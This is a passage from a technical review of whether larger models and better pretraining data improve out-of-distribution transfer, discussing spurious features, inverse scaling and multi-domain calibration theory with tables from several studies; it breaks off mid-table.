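Some of these pairs help separate the effects of parameters, data and computation. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with about the same computation, but Chinchilla has far fewer parameters and was trained on far more text. The two GPT-3 models were trained on the same number of tokens, so they differ in parameters and computation. The two smallest PaLM models differ in all three.

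To measure the effect of variety as well, researchers have to train models of each size on several corpora that differ in variety, using the same number of tokens from each. A complete design would also repeat this for several token counts. That is expensive, and most studies omit part of this design.

### Size and corpus varied separately

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, came close to the complete design. They pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random seeds per combination, and tested them on ten multiple-choice tasks. For about 80% of the pairs of corpora, the one that gave better results with 150 million parameters also gave better results with 1 billion, whereas guessing would be right for half the pairs.

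So a good corpus for a small model tends to be good for a larger one too, and the choice of corpus still matters for larger models, at least up to 1 billion parameters. But Magnusson and colleagues used 100 tokens per parameter throughout, so they cannot separate the effect of parameters from that of tokens. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a similar experiment with the same limitation, using three web corpora, four model sizes and 20 tokens per parameter.

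Some of the public *DataDecide* models could help test the coverage explanation without new pretraining. One of the corpora, Dolma, comes in versions with and without its Reddit posts. Comparing how well models trained on each version classify the sentiment of tweets would show whether informal text in pretraining matters, and whether it matters less in larger models. However, models this small may be poor at sentiment whatever their data.

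Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, compared 92 existing open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They predicted each model's scores on 12 benchmarks from its number of parameters and training tokens, then added details of its architecture and data, such as the proportion of code. This improved the predictions on every benchmark, by 3% to 28% in relative terms. The percentages measure the improvement in prediction, not the share of the gain from scale that these details explain. Developers who can afford larger models may also prepare their data more carefully. If so, part of the apparent effect of size in the simpler predictions comes from better data.

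A recent comparison of fine-tuned models suggests that the choice of pretrained model can matter more than its size. *Zuse* (2026), which describes models for decision tasks in European languages, reports that Qwen3.5-4B correctly labelled 75.4% of texts from held-out sources and Qwen3.8-27B 85.4% after fine-tuning on the same data. The two models come from different generations, so size may not explain the whole gain. In another comparison on identical data, Qwen3.5 scored 77.8% with 4 billion parameters and 80.0% with 9 billion. EuroLLM-22B scored 75.8%, lower than both and almost ten points below the similarly sized Qwen3.8-27B. Each result comes from a single run, and the pretrained models differ in more than their training corpora.

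Some differences between corpora hardly matter. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares models of 28 to 124 million parameters trained on either ordinary web text or a simplified version of it. Both groups of models did about equally well on language-understanding tasks, but the test was not very sensitive. The smallest models averaged 58.5% with the ordinary text and 59.9% with the simplified text, only slightly above the 57.3% obtained by always choosing the most common label.

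### Lower loss

Perhaps parameters, tokens and computation all help in the same way, by making the model better at predicting text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with over 6,000 checkpoints, saved at different points in the training of many models. For each one, they compared the loss on general text, $L_x$, with the loss on the correct answers to questions in benchmarks such as HellaSwag, $L_y$. The two were related by

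$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given corpus could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ come from fitting the curve.

Models of different sizes trained on the same corpus fell on the same curve relating loss on general text to benchmark performance, so a larger model did better on the benchmarks only as much as its lower loss would predict. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, while changing the architecture hardly moved it. Effective robustness therefore changed with the corpus but not with model size. Awadalla and colleagues had found something similar in question answering, where fine-tuned models of very different sizes lay close to one trend.

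This is evidence against the idea that size gives a model extra ability to transfer, beyond what we would expect from how well it predicts text in general. A developer who wants a lower loss on tweets can still get it by using a larger model.

The paper also allows a rough comparison of how much model size and corpus contribute. The table gives losses (lower is better) for Llama models after about 8 billion tokens, averaged over five benchmarks and again without MMLU.

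| Corpus | 365M parameters: all five | 417M: all five | 365M: without MMLU | 417M: without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.36 | 4.04 | 4.58 | 4.49 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | 5.02 | 4.68 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| C4 | 4.92 | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.65 |

Over all five benchmarks, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of C4 lowers the larger model's loss by 0.74, while 14% more parameters lowers it by 0.14 to 0.34, depending on the corpus. Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions, as one might expect from a corpus of educational pages. Without MMLU, its advantage over C4 shrinks to 0.16, and the extra parameters lower the loss by 0.09 to 0.29. The relative contributions of parameters and data therefore depend on which benchmarks are used and how large the change in each is.

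Whether two models have the same loss depends on the text used to measure it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examines models trained on the C4 and RedPajama corpora. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to performance on HellaSwag. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to perform much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. Shi and colleagues found the same kind of problem with reference datasets for image models.

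### Equal loss with unequal transfer

Two models can have the same pretraining loss and still behave differently on new text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Position*. Suppose every training text is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb" or "aaabbb". Two rules hold for these texts: each has as many a's as b's, and no "a" comes after a "b".

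Two models may respond differently to the prompt "abaa", which already breaks the second rule. One adds "bb" to make the numbers of a's and b's equal, and the other stops immediately. No training text begins with "abaa", so the models can still make the same predictions on all training text and have the same loss.

The reason is visible in the formula for $\varepsilon$, the excess loss in Saunshi and colleagues' bound:

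$$\varepsilon = \sum_s p(s) \sum_w p(w \mid s)\,\ln\frac{p(w \mid s)}{q(w \mid s)}.$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of predictions in pretraining that follow the context $s$, $p(w \mid s)$ is the true probability of the next token and $q(w \mid s)$ is the model's. The model's predictions after $s$ have no effect on the loss if $p(s) = 0$, and very little if $s$ is rare. Suppose one prediction in a million follows $s$, and the model gives the right tokens less than 1% of the probability they should have, which adds 5 to the loss on those predictions. The total loss rises by only 0.000005.

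Reizinger and colleagues trained a small Transformer on texts of this kind and gave it prompts that broke the second rule. It still made the numbers equal 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, whereas an untrained model never did. They then added training that encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. The resulting models had the same loss on ordinary test texts but followed the first rule at very different rates. The experiment shows that a low loss alone cannot rule out a model like the one they deliberately made worse, although ordinary pretraining might never produce it. How a model handles unfamiliar prompts also depends on which solutions its architecture and training method favour.

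A model's size may affect which solution training finds. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text from three sources, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Once the models were close to that limit, making them larger barely changed the loss, but linear classifiers trained on their features still improved by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on the three kinds of text.

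They explain this by flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights do not raise the loss much. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training with small random batches drifts towards flatter solutions even after the loss has stopped falling. A large network can reproduce any solution of a smaller one, for example by setting the extra weights to zero, so its flattest solution is at least as flat. In one experiment, as model size increased, sharpness fell from 19.8 to 12.6 (lower is flatter) and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

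Liu, Xie and colleagues report a result that bears on Saunshi and colleagues' theorem about next-word probabilities. They trained a classifier on the exact probabilities of the missing words, which are the predictions with the lowest possible loss. It scored 71.2% on a task where a classifier trained on a trained model's features scored 89.9%. Good predictions evidently do not account for everything useful in the features.

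These findings seem to conflict with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who saw no benefit from size at equal loss. One possible reason is that models trained on real text are still far from the lowest possible loss, while the effect of size was clearest close to it. The measures also differ, since one study fitted classifiers and the other used the model's own predictions. Liu, Xie and colleagues also tested their models mainly on the kind of text they had trained on, and left shifted text to future work. So a larger model may have better features for a new task without handling new kinds of text any better.

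### Learning from rare counterexamples

Scale could also help a model make better use of its fine-tuning data. A labelled dataset with a spurious feature often contains a few examples where that feature predicts the wrong label. If a model can learn from these examples, it can avoid relying on the feature.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They used the natural language inference dataset MNLI, where a second sentence that repeats the words of the first usually follows from it. HANS is a test set built to expose models that rely on this cue. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", although it contains every word of that sentence.

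The researchers also fine-tuned models on QQP, a dataset of question pairs, some of which are paraphrases, and tested them on PAWS. The two sentences in a PAWS pair contain nearly the same words, but often differ in meaning because two words are swapped. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, not pretrained | 110M | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
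| BERT Base | 110M | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 340M | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 125M | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 355M | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, roughly tripling the parameters adds 8.9 points with the smaller corpus and 3.0 with the larger one. Using ten times as much text adds 11.6 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger. Each increase therefore helps less when the other has already been made, which is another reason why no fixed share of the gain can be attributed to size. RoBERTa's different training procedure may also account for some of the gain.

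About 0.2% of MNLI's 393,000 examples (727) are like those in HANS where all the words match but the second sentence does not follow. To find out whether models were learning from such cases, Tu and colleagues removed training examples in which the second sentence did not follow, starting with those where the most words matched. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop.

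Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning from a few counterexamples, but it had not taught them to ignore the cue when the training data contained none. Learning from the counterexamples also took longer than learning the main task. BERT Base's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when ordinary test accuracy levels off would miss this improvement.

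The benefit is limited on PAWS, where no model reached even 50%. QQP has only 247 pairs like those in PAWS, and such pairs are also harder to learn from. Every model soon reached 100% when fine-tuned directly on HANS examples, but the models struggled to reach 90% with nearly 12,000 examples from PAWS. PAWS sentences average about 21 words, compared with nine in HANS, and the changes in meaning are subtler.

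### Larger models on several test sets

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined much larger models, including versions of OPT and OLMo2 with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 128 examples from one of two inference datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on that dataset and seven others. The table gives some accuracies after fine-tuning on SNLI, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would give 50%.

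| Model | SNLI | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2 | 78.6 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 7B | 90.6 | 70.7 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| OLMo2 13B | 80.4 | 61.4 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B transfers well to MNLI but is at chance on PAWS, where increasing the number of parameters elevenfold did not improve OPT's performance. OLMo2 32B is about the same size and scores 20 points higher on PAWS, so something other than the number of parameters must explain most of that difference.

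OLMo2 13B did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version on all seven other datasets after fine-tuning on SNLI, and on six of seven after fine-tuning on MNLI. It also did worse on the dataset it was fine-tuned on, so it probably failed to learn the task properly from so few examples. The result is better evidence of how unreliable such fine-tuning is than of how well larger models transfer.

The small number of examples may also explain the low scores on HANS. If about 0.2% of MNLI consists of HANS-like counterexamples, only about one in five random samples of 128 examples would contain any. OPT 30B scored 59.3% on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, while RoBERTa Large, with little more than 1% of the parameters, had scored 77.1% after training on the full dataset. The two studies used different fine-tuning methods, but the contrast suggests that a larger model cannot easily make up for missing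 counterexamples.

Boglioni and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar dataset does well on others. An ordinary correlation would be misleading, because scores on all the datasets tend to rise as the model learns the task. They therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy predicts. For a checkpoint $t$ and an out-of-distribution dataset $d$, let $s_t^d$ be the accuracy on $d$ and $f^d(s_t^{\text{in}})$ the accuracy predicted from the in-distribution accuracy $s_t^{\text{in}}$. The remainder is

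$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{in}}),$$

and the partial correlation between two datasets is the ordinary correlation between their remainders over all checkpoints. Suppose a checkpoint scores 60% on HANS and 53% on PAWS, when its accuracy on SNLI predicts 55% and 56%. Its remainders are +5 and −3. If checkpoints with a positive remainder on HANS usually have a negative one on PAWS, the partial correlation is negative, even if both scores rise during training.

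The researchers found that the same two datasets could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and that larger models did not have stronger correlations. An improvement on one test set is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle other shifts better, whatever its size.

### Ignoring a distracting task

On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger and then recovers. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 competition, collected 11 tasks on which larger models scored lower. Wei and colleagues then tested PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. Accuracy fell and then rose in the largest model on six of the tasks, fell with size on four, and rose throughout on one. The table gives accuracies in per cent for four of the 11 tasks.

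| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a bet by its odds when the outcome is known | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Answering a question that contains "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Applying a rule of logic (modus tollens) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Using a symbol with a new meaning | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

They suggest this happens because each task contains an easier, distracting one. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) illustrates this with a negated question about beagles. A small model has not learned what a beagle is, so it guesses. A larger one has learned that a beagle is a type of dog and gives that answer, ignoring the "not". An even larger model may be able to use both the fact and the "not". A spurious feature could distract a model in the same way, and Yuan and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the V-shaped results in BOSS.

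The three larger PaLM models all trained on 780 billion tokens, so the recovery between 62 and 540 billion parameters did not require more text. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on only 40 billion tokens, which makes the first part of each curve harder to interpret. Its perfect score in logic probably results from always choosing the same answer rather than from reasoning.

Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative and did not test it directly. When the prompt included one worked example with its reasoning, the largest model's accuracy on negated questions rose from 40.0% to 89.0%. The model must already have been able to handle "not", so size had given it an ability that it did not use by default. PaLM dates from 2022, so these scores are not a reliable guide to current models.

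### Size, data and calibration in image models

One of the broadest studies of how scale affects both transfer and calibration is on images. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained models with 3 to 600 million parameters. Like Teterwak and colleagues, they used mostly DomainBed datasets and kept one domain for testing.

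Within most families of models, out-of-distribution error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. On PACS, a dataset of photographs and drawings, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 scored 82.8%, 88.2% and 89.2% on the unseen domain. Their in-distribution accuracy stayed between 96% and 97%, so the larger networks improved mainly on the unseen domain. On VLCS, which combines four collections of ordinary photographs, the same networks scored 73.9%, 72.7% and 73.7%, with no gain from size.

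More pretraining data also helped when the architecture stayed the same. The larger datasets had about ten times as many images as the smallest, but also up to 22 times as many categories, so the comparison does not separate the effect of quantity from that of variety. Architecture mattered too. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, ConvNeXt-small scored 76.2% and ResNet-152 scored 65.4%, although ResNet-152 has slightly more parameters.

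Expected calibration error on the unseen domain followed much the same pattern, falling roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters and further with more pretraining data. This differs from the older finding by Guo and colleagues that large networks were overconfident on test images from the same source as the training images. *Zuse* reports a similar trend in its language models, whose calibration error fell from 0.032 with 4 billion parameters to 0.016 with 27 billion.

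Naganuma and colleagues suggest that larger models transfer better partly because they are better calibrated, and so less overconfident about cues that hold in only some domains. Their results are consistent with this but do not show that one caused the other, because accuracy and calibration changed together with model size and data. Zero-shot CLIP models were an exception, since their calibration became worse as the image network grew, although they were nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned models.

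## Why calibration across domains would imply transfer

A mathematical argument supports the link between calibration and transfer that Naganuma and colleagues observed in image models. If a classifier's probabilities are right in many domains, it cannot depend much on a cue whose meaning changes between them. The argument works well for simple models, but it needs conditions that are hard to check in large ones.

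### A cue with two meanings

In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, an early study of review classification, Turney (2002) points out that "unpredictable" can be praise for a film's plot and a complaint about a car's steering. Suppose a classifier learns from film and car reviews how often each cue goes with a positive label, regardless of whether the review is about a film or a car. The table gives invented figures for "unpredictable" and "would recommend", which means the same in both domains.

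| Cue | Domain | Reviews | Actually positive | Classifier's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unpredictable" | Films | 800 | 90% | 74% |
| "unpredictable" | Cars | 200 | 10% | 74% |
| "unpredictable" | Both | 1,000 | 74% | 74% |
| "would recommend" | Films | 800 | 95% | 95% |
| "would recommend" | Cars | 200 | 95% | 95% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on the pooled reviews, but its probability that a review containing "unpredictable" is positive is 16 points too low for films and 64 points too high for cars. A developer who checked only the pooled figures would see nothing wrong until the classifier gave a 74% probability of being positive to a review of an oven with an "unpredictable" thermostat.

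A classifier can still use the word "unpredictable" and be calibrated in both domains if it takes context into account, giving a 90% probability of a positive review for films and 10% for cars. Turney's method used a little context by scoring two-word phrases instead of single adjectives. Calibration within each domain therefore only requires a model to stop treating the word as the same evidence everywhere.

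### Calibration and invariance

*On calibration and out-of-domain generalization* (Shalit, 2022) presents the theory linking calibration across domains to transfer, based on work by Shalit, Yoav Wald, Amir Feder and Daniel Greenfeld that appeared in 2021. The theory concerns classifiers trained on labelled data from several domains, so applying it to pretrained language models means extending it beyond that setting.

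Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to the label $Y = 1$, and let $E$ be the domain that a text comes from. The classifier has multi-domain calibration if, for every training domain $e$ and every probability $p$ that it gives there,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p,\; E = e) = p.$$

A classifier is invariant if the left-hand side is the same in every training domain, whether or not it equals $p$. Someone who knows the output of an invariant classifier learns nothing more about the label by finding out which of these domains the text came from. The classifier in the example is not invariant, because a review with an output of 74% is probably positive if it is about a film and probably negative if it is about a car.

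A lemma links the two properties:

- A classifier that is calibrated in every training domain is invariant. If 80% of the texts given 80% are positive in each domain, the share is obviously the same in each.
- An invariant classifier can become calibrated in every training domain through a change to its outputs alone. Suppose that 85% of the texts given 70% are positive in every domain. Replacing 70% with 85% corrects the output everywhere, and it cannot raise the mean squared error in any domain, because the true frequency is the single number that minimises it.

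No such correction exists for "unpredictable", since the output of 74% would have to become 90% and 10% at once.

The lemma is useful because invariance is hard to train for directly, while there are many established tools for measuring and improving calibration. But it assumes exact calibration, which no real model has. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves an approximate version. If a suitably weighted average of the squared calibration error is at most $\alpha$, then no change to the outputs alone can lower the mean squared error in any of the domains by more than $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. With typical errors of one percentage point, $\alpha$ is 0.0001 and the limit is 0.02, which is small compared with the mean squared error of 0.25 from always answering 50%.

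Differences in label frequency between domains can also cause poor calibration. In the earlier example, a review containing "fine" was more likely to be positive in the shop than in the training set only because the shop had more positive reviews overall. A classifier that relied on "fine" would be poorly calibrated on the shop's reviews, the training set or both, even though writers used the word in the same way. Shalit's setting excludes such cases by assuming that the domain does not directly affect the label. Review sites and Twitter may well differ in their share of favourable texts, so poor calibration on them is not by itself proof that a model uses spurious features.

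### Why enough domains force the weights to zero

Calibration in two or three domains might be a coincidence. For a simple kind of model, Shalit and his collaborators prove how many domains are enough to rule that out.

Suppose positive ($y = +1$) and negative ($y = -1$) texts are equally common. Each text has some stable features, which behave the same way in every domain, and $d$ spurious ones. In domain $i$, the spurious features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ vary between domains. A linear classifier computes a score $s$ as a weighted sum of the features, with fixed weights $w$ on the spurious ones, and converts $s$ into a probability. The weights and the conversion are the same in every domain. The theorem is that if this classifier is calibrated in more than $2d$ domains in general position (roughly, domains whose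 means and covariances do not line up in some special way), then $w = 0$.

The proof compares how much evidence a score provides in each domain. Let the average score be $m_i$ for positive texts and $-m_i$ for negative ones, with variance $v_i$ for both. For normal distributions, the log-odds that a text with score $s$ is positive are

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1 \mid s)}{P(y=-1 \mid s)} = \frac{2\,m_i}{v_i}\,s.$$

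The classifier converts scores to probabilities in the same way in every domain, so it can be calibrated in all of them only if $m_i/v_i is the same in each. This holds when $w = 0$, because the score then depends only on the stable features. If $w$ is not zero, both $m_i$ and $v_i$ change with the domain, and each additional domain adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. With enough domains that differ sufficiently, only $w = 0$ satisfies all the equations.

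Take one spurious feature with a weight of 1, and let the stable features contribute 1 to the average score and 1 to the variance:

| Domain | Spurious feature: mean in positive texts | Its variance | $m_i$ | $v_i$ | True probability of "positive" at a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Novels | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 88% |
| Cars | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 50% |

A classifier that gives 88% at a score of 1 is correct for both films and novels. The cue is stronger in novels but also noisier, so the score is equally good evidence in both domains. Checking calibration on these two domains therefore cannot reveal the problem, but adding cars does. If the variances were always equal, $d + 1$ domains would be enough. The theorem requires $d$ more to rule out coincidences like the one between films and novels.

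The number of domains required grows quickly with the number of spurious features. If 100 of the 768 features in the smallest GPT-2 were spurious for sentiment, a linear classifier on top of the model would have to be calibrated in more than 200 domains. The web certainly contains that many kinds of text, but a labelled sentiment dataset rarely does.

### Training models to be calibrated in every domain

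Shalit and his collaborators also turned the idea into a training method, CLOvE, which adds a penalty for miscalibration to the usual loss. For $m$ examples from domain $e$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction for example $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $f_i$ be the model's confidence in it. The penalty is

$$r = \sum_e r_e, \qquad r_e = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - f_i)(c_j - f_j)\,k(f_i, f_j),$$

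where the function $k$ gives more weight to pairs of examples with similar confidence. If a model is overconfident at some level of confidence, the differences $c_i - f_i$ there are negative on average, and their products add up to a positive penalty.

For the reviews containing "unpredictable", all the confidences are equal, so if $k = 1$ for equal confidences, $r_e$ is the squared difference between accuracy and confidence. This is 0.16², or about 0.03, for films and 0.64², or about 0.41, for cars. The penalty would be zero if it were computed on the pooled reviews, because the errors would cancel, and summing over domains prevents this.

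The method's clearest test is Colored MNIST, in which a model must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits are coloured so that colour predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test domain. Shalit analyses a simplified version with two inputs, shape and colour. In one setting, shape indicates the wrong label in 5% of cases in every domain, while colour does so in 10% of cases in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

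Consider a classifier that simply learns the correct probabilities for the two training domains pooled in equal parts. It always chooses the label that the shape suggests, and colour affects only its confidence. Its confidence and accuracy, in per cent, work out as follows:

| Case | Confidence | Accuracy, first training domain | Accuracy, second training domain | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
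| Shape and colour agree | 99.1 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 67.9 |
| Shape and colour disagree | 77.0 | 67.9 | 82.6 | 99.4 |

Confidence is off by at most nine points in the training domains but by 22 to 31 in the test. Small differences between training domains can therefore indicate much larger errors elsewhere. Overall accuracy is still 95% in all three domains, so using a spurious feature does not always make a classifier less accurate. If shape misled in 25% of cases, however, the same approach would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and accuracy would fall from 90% and 80% in training to 10% in the test.

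CLOvE ignores colour in the simplified task. The usual practical form of invariant risk minimisation, an earlier method with the same aim, still uses colour, because a classifier that does so can satisfy the method's conditions with a lower training loss than one that ignores it. Shalit reports that the methods performed about equally well on the actual images in most settings, although the earlier method's failure could be reproduced.

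The team also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic changes of domain, such as tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images (FMoW). They either used the CLOvE penalty to train three new layers on top of a model's final representation, or adjusted an existing model's outputs. Improving calibration across the training domains raised performance on unseen ones. Shalit himself describes the existing benchmarks as flawed.

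The gains from adjusting outputs are also weak evidence that calibration removes spurious features. The adjustment, isotonic regression, changes the outputs without reversing their order, so a model that ranks "unpredictable steering" above "reliable steering" will never rank it lower afterwards. In a task with two labels, the adjustment can change accuracy only by moving some outputs across the 50% threshold. Training with the penalty is the better test of the theory because it can change what the model relies on.

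### When only the mix of texts changes

A related property, multicalibration, requires calibration in many overlapping groups instead of a few separate domains. A review might belong to "films", "short texts" and "written in 2020" at the same time. The idea comes from research on fairness, where the groups are usually groups of people.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show that it helps when a model moves to a new population. They assume covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Let $c(x)$ be the number of times more common an input $x$ is in the target population than in the source. Then

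$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[Y - f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[c(X)\,(Y - f(X))].$$

The left-hand side is the error in the model's estimate of an average, such as the share of positive reviews. The right-hand side involves only the source. If a model's errors nearly cancel on the source under every weighting $c$ in some large collection, its estimate will be nearly right for every target that corresponds to one of those weightings, including targets nobody considered during training. For a target outside the collection, the guarantee weakens with the target's distance from the nearest weighting in the collection.

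In the review example, suppose the mix changes from 80% films to 20%. Among reviews containing "unpredictable", the positive share falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The classifier that gives 74% to all of them is wrong by 48 points. One that gives 90% for films and 10% for cars gets the new share right without retraining.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 15-year death rates in two American household surveys, with about 20,000 people in each. The rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target, so reusing the source's rate would be wrong by 10.1 percentage points. A random forest (a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees) was wrong by 1.1 points, and by 0.5 after an adjustment for multicalibration. The usual approach, which reweights the source data to resemble the known target, was wrong by 2.4 points. The adjustment also reduced the random forest's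 error in 11 of 12 demographic groups. The error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8 for people aged 18 to 24, but rose from 0.5 to 2.2 for those aged 75 and over.

In a second experiment, on voting, they created increasingly extreme shifts between source and target. A version of the method that searched for miscalibrated groups with linear regression kept its errors low. A version that used decision trees did well when the shift was tree-like but had considerable errors otherwise. Choosing the groups therefore amounts to guessing which shifts will occur.

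An accurate average is a weaker result than accurate labels for single texts. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to prediction and uncertainty estimates, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration carries over to the new population. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough collection of groups, a multicalibrated model comes close to the best possible predictor in every target population under covariate shift. But the theorem requires calibration far beyond that of any real model. A model with ten different outputs would need a squared calibration error of about $4 \times 10^{-17}$ to guarantee a mean squared error within 0.03 of the best possible.

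These results depend on the relation between input and label staying the same. Wu and colleagues also let the groups depend on the label as well as the text, which covers some concept shifts. They show that if the collection includes a weighting by the label itself, only a model that always gives the right answer can pass the test. This is impossible when labels are noisy, so no model can be calibrated under every conceivable shift.

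### What calibration does not guarantee

Calibration does not imply accuracy: where labels are balanced, a classifier that always answers 50% is calibrated in every domain and useless. More generally, a calibrated classifier with two labels has an accuracy of

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(f(X),\, 1 - f(X))\bigr],$$

which is its average confidence. If it gives 90% or 10% to every review, it labels 90% of them correctly. If it remains calibrated on tweets but gives them only 60% or 40%, it labels 60% correctly. Its probabilities have transferred perfectly and its accuracy has dropped by 30 points. So the calibration explanation needs a second part, which is that the model still finds enough stable evidence in the new domain to be confident.

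Shalit addresses the problem of the useless classifier by requiring a representation that is informative as well as free of spurious features. CLOvE keeps the ordinary prediction loss alongside the penalty, and the slides suggest choosing between models by weighing accuracy against calibration error on the training domains. This is reasonable for training, but it means that low calibration error alone is not a good reason to expect good transfer.

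The theorem about weights covers only linear classifiers, and Shalit lists non-linear models and models with very many parameters as open problems. A large network could recognise which domain a text comes from and apply a separate rule in each. It would then be calibrated in every training domain but have no rule for a new one. It could also memorise its training examples and answer them all correctly with 100% confidence, whatever cues it used, so calibration is informative only on held-out texts. Li and Webb's experiments suggest that a large variety of training cases makes separate rules harder to learn than a general one, but the theorem does not cover this.

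Even a linear classifier can fail if a new domain changes something that never varied in training. Suppose "great" is praise in every kind of review in the training data but sarcastic in many tweets, as in "Great, another cancelled train." Calibration on reviews does not stop the model from relying on the word. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming general position, which requires the training domains to differ in how every spurious feature behaves. Shalit describes this condition as mild, which is true for randomly chosen means and covariances, but real domains are not random, and review sites in particular have a lot in common.

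The first open question Shalit lists is whether calibration is a "red herring". By the lemma, multi-domain calibration and invariance are almost the same property, so calibration may be a sign that a model has avoided spurious features rather than the reason it did. Varied training data could produce both. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without a calibration penalty comes closer to isolating the effect of calibration than comparing existing models, although the penalty may also change a model in other ways.

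## Whether language models' calibration explains their transfer

Calibration can explain transfer only if language models are calibrated on many kinds of text and this contributes to their accuracy. The first condition is partly met, since pretrained models that answer questions directly are well calibrated on quite different datasets, but fine-tuned ones usually become overconfident when the data change. Evidence for the second condition is much weaker, because several methods greatly change a model's calibration with almost no effect on its accuracy.

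### Fine-tuned models on shifted data

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and compared them with older networks such as ESIM, which uses GloVe word vectors. They left out sentiment analysis because they wanted tasks where accuracy falls sharply under shift. For natural language inference, they trained on SNLI and used MNLI as the shifted test. For recognising paraphrases, they trained on Quora questions (QQP) and used tweets as the shifted test. For choosing how a description continues, they trained on SWAG and used HellaSWAG, a version designed to be hard for models, as the shifted test. The table gives averages over five runs, with expected calibration error in percentage points.

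| Shift | Model | Accuracy, in-distribution | Accuracy, shifted | Calibration error, in-distribution | Calibration error, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| | BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| QQP to tweets | ESIM | 87.8 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| | BERT | 90.3 | 87.6 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 86.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
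| SWAG to HellaSWAG | ESIM | 52.1 | 32.1 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
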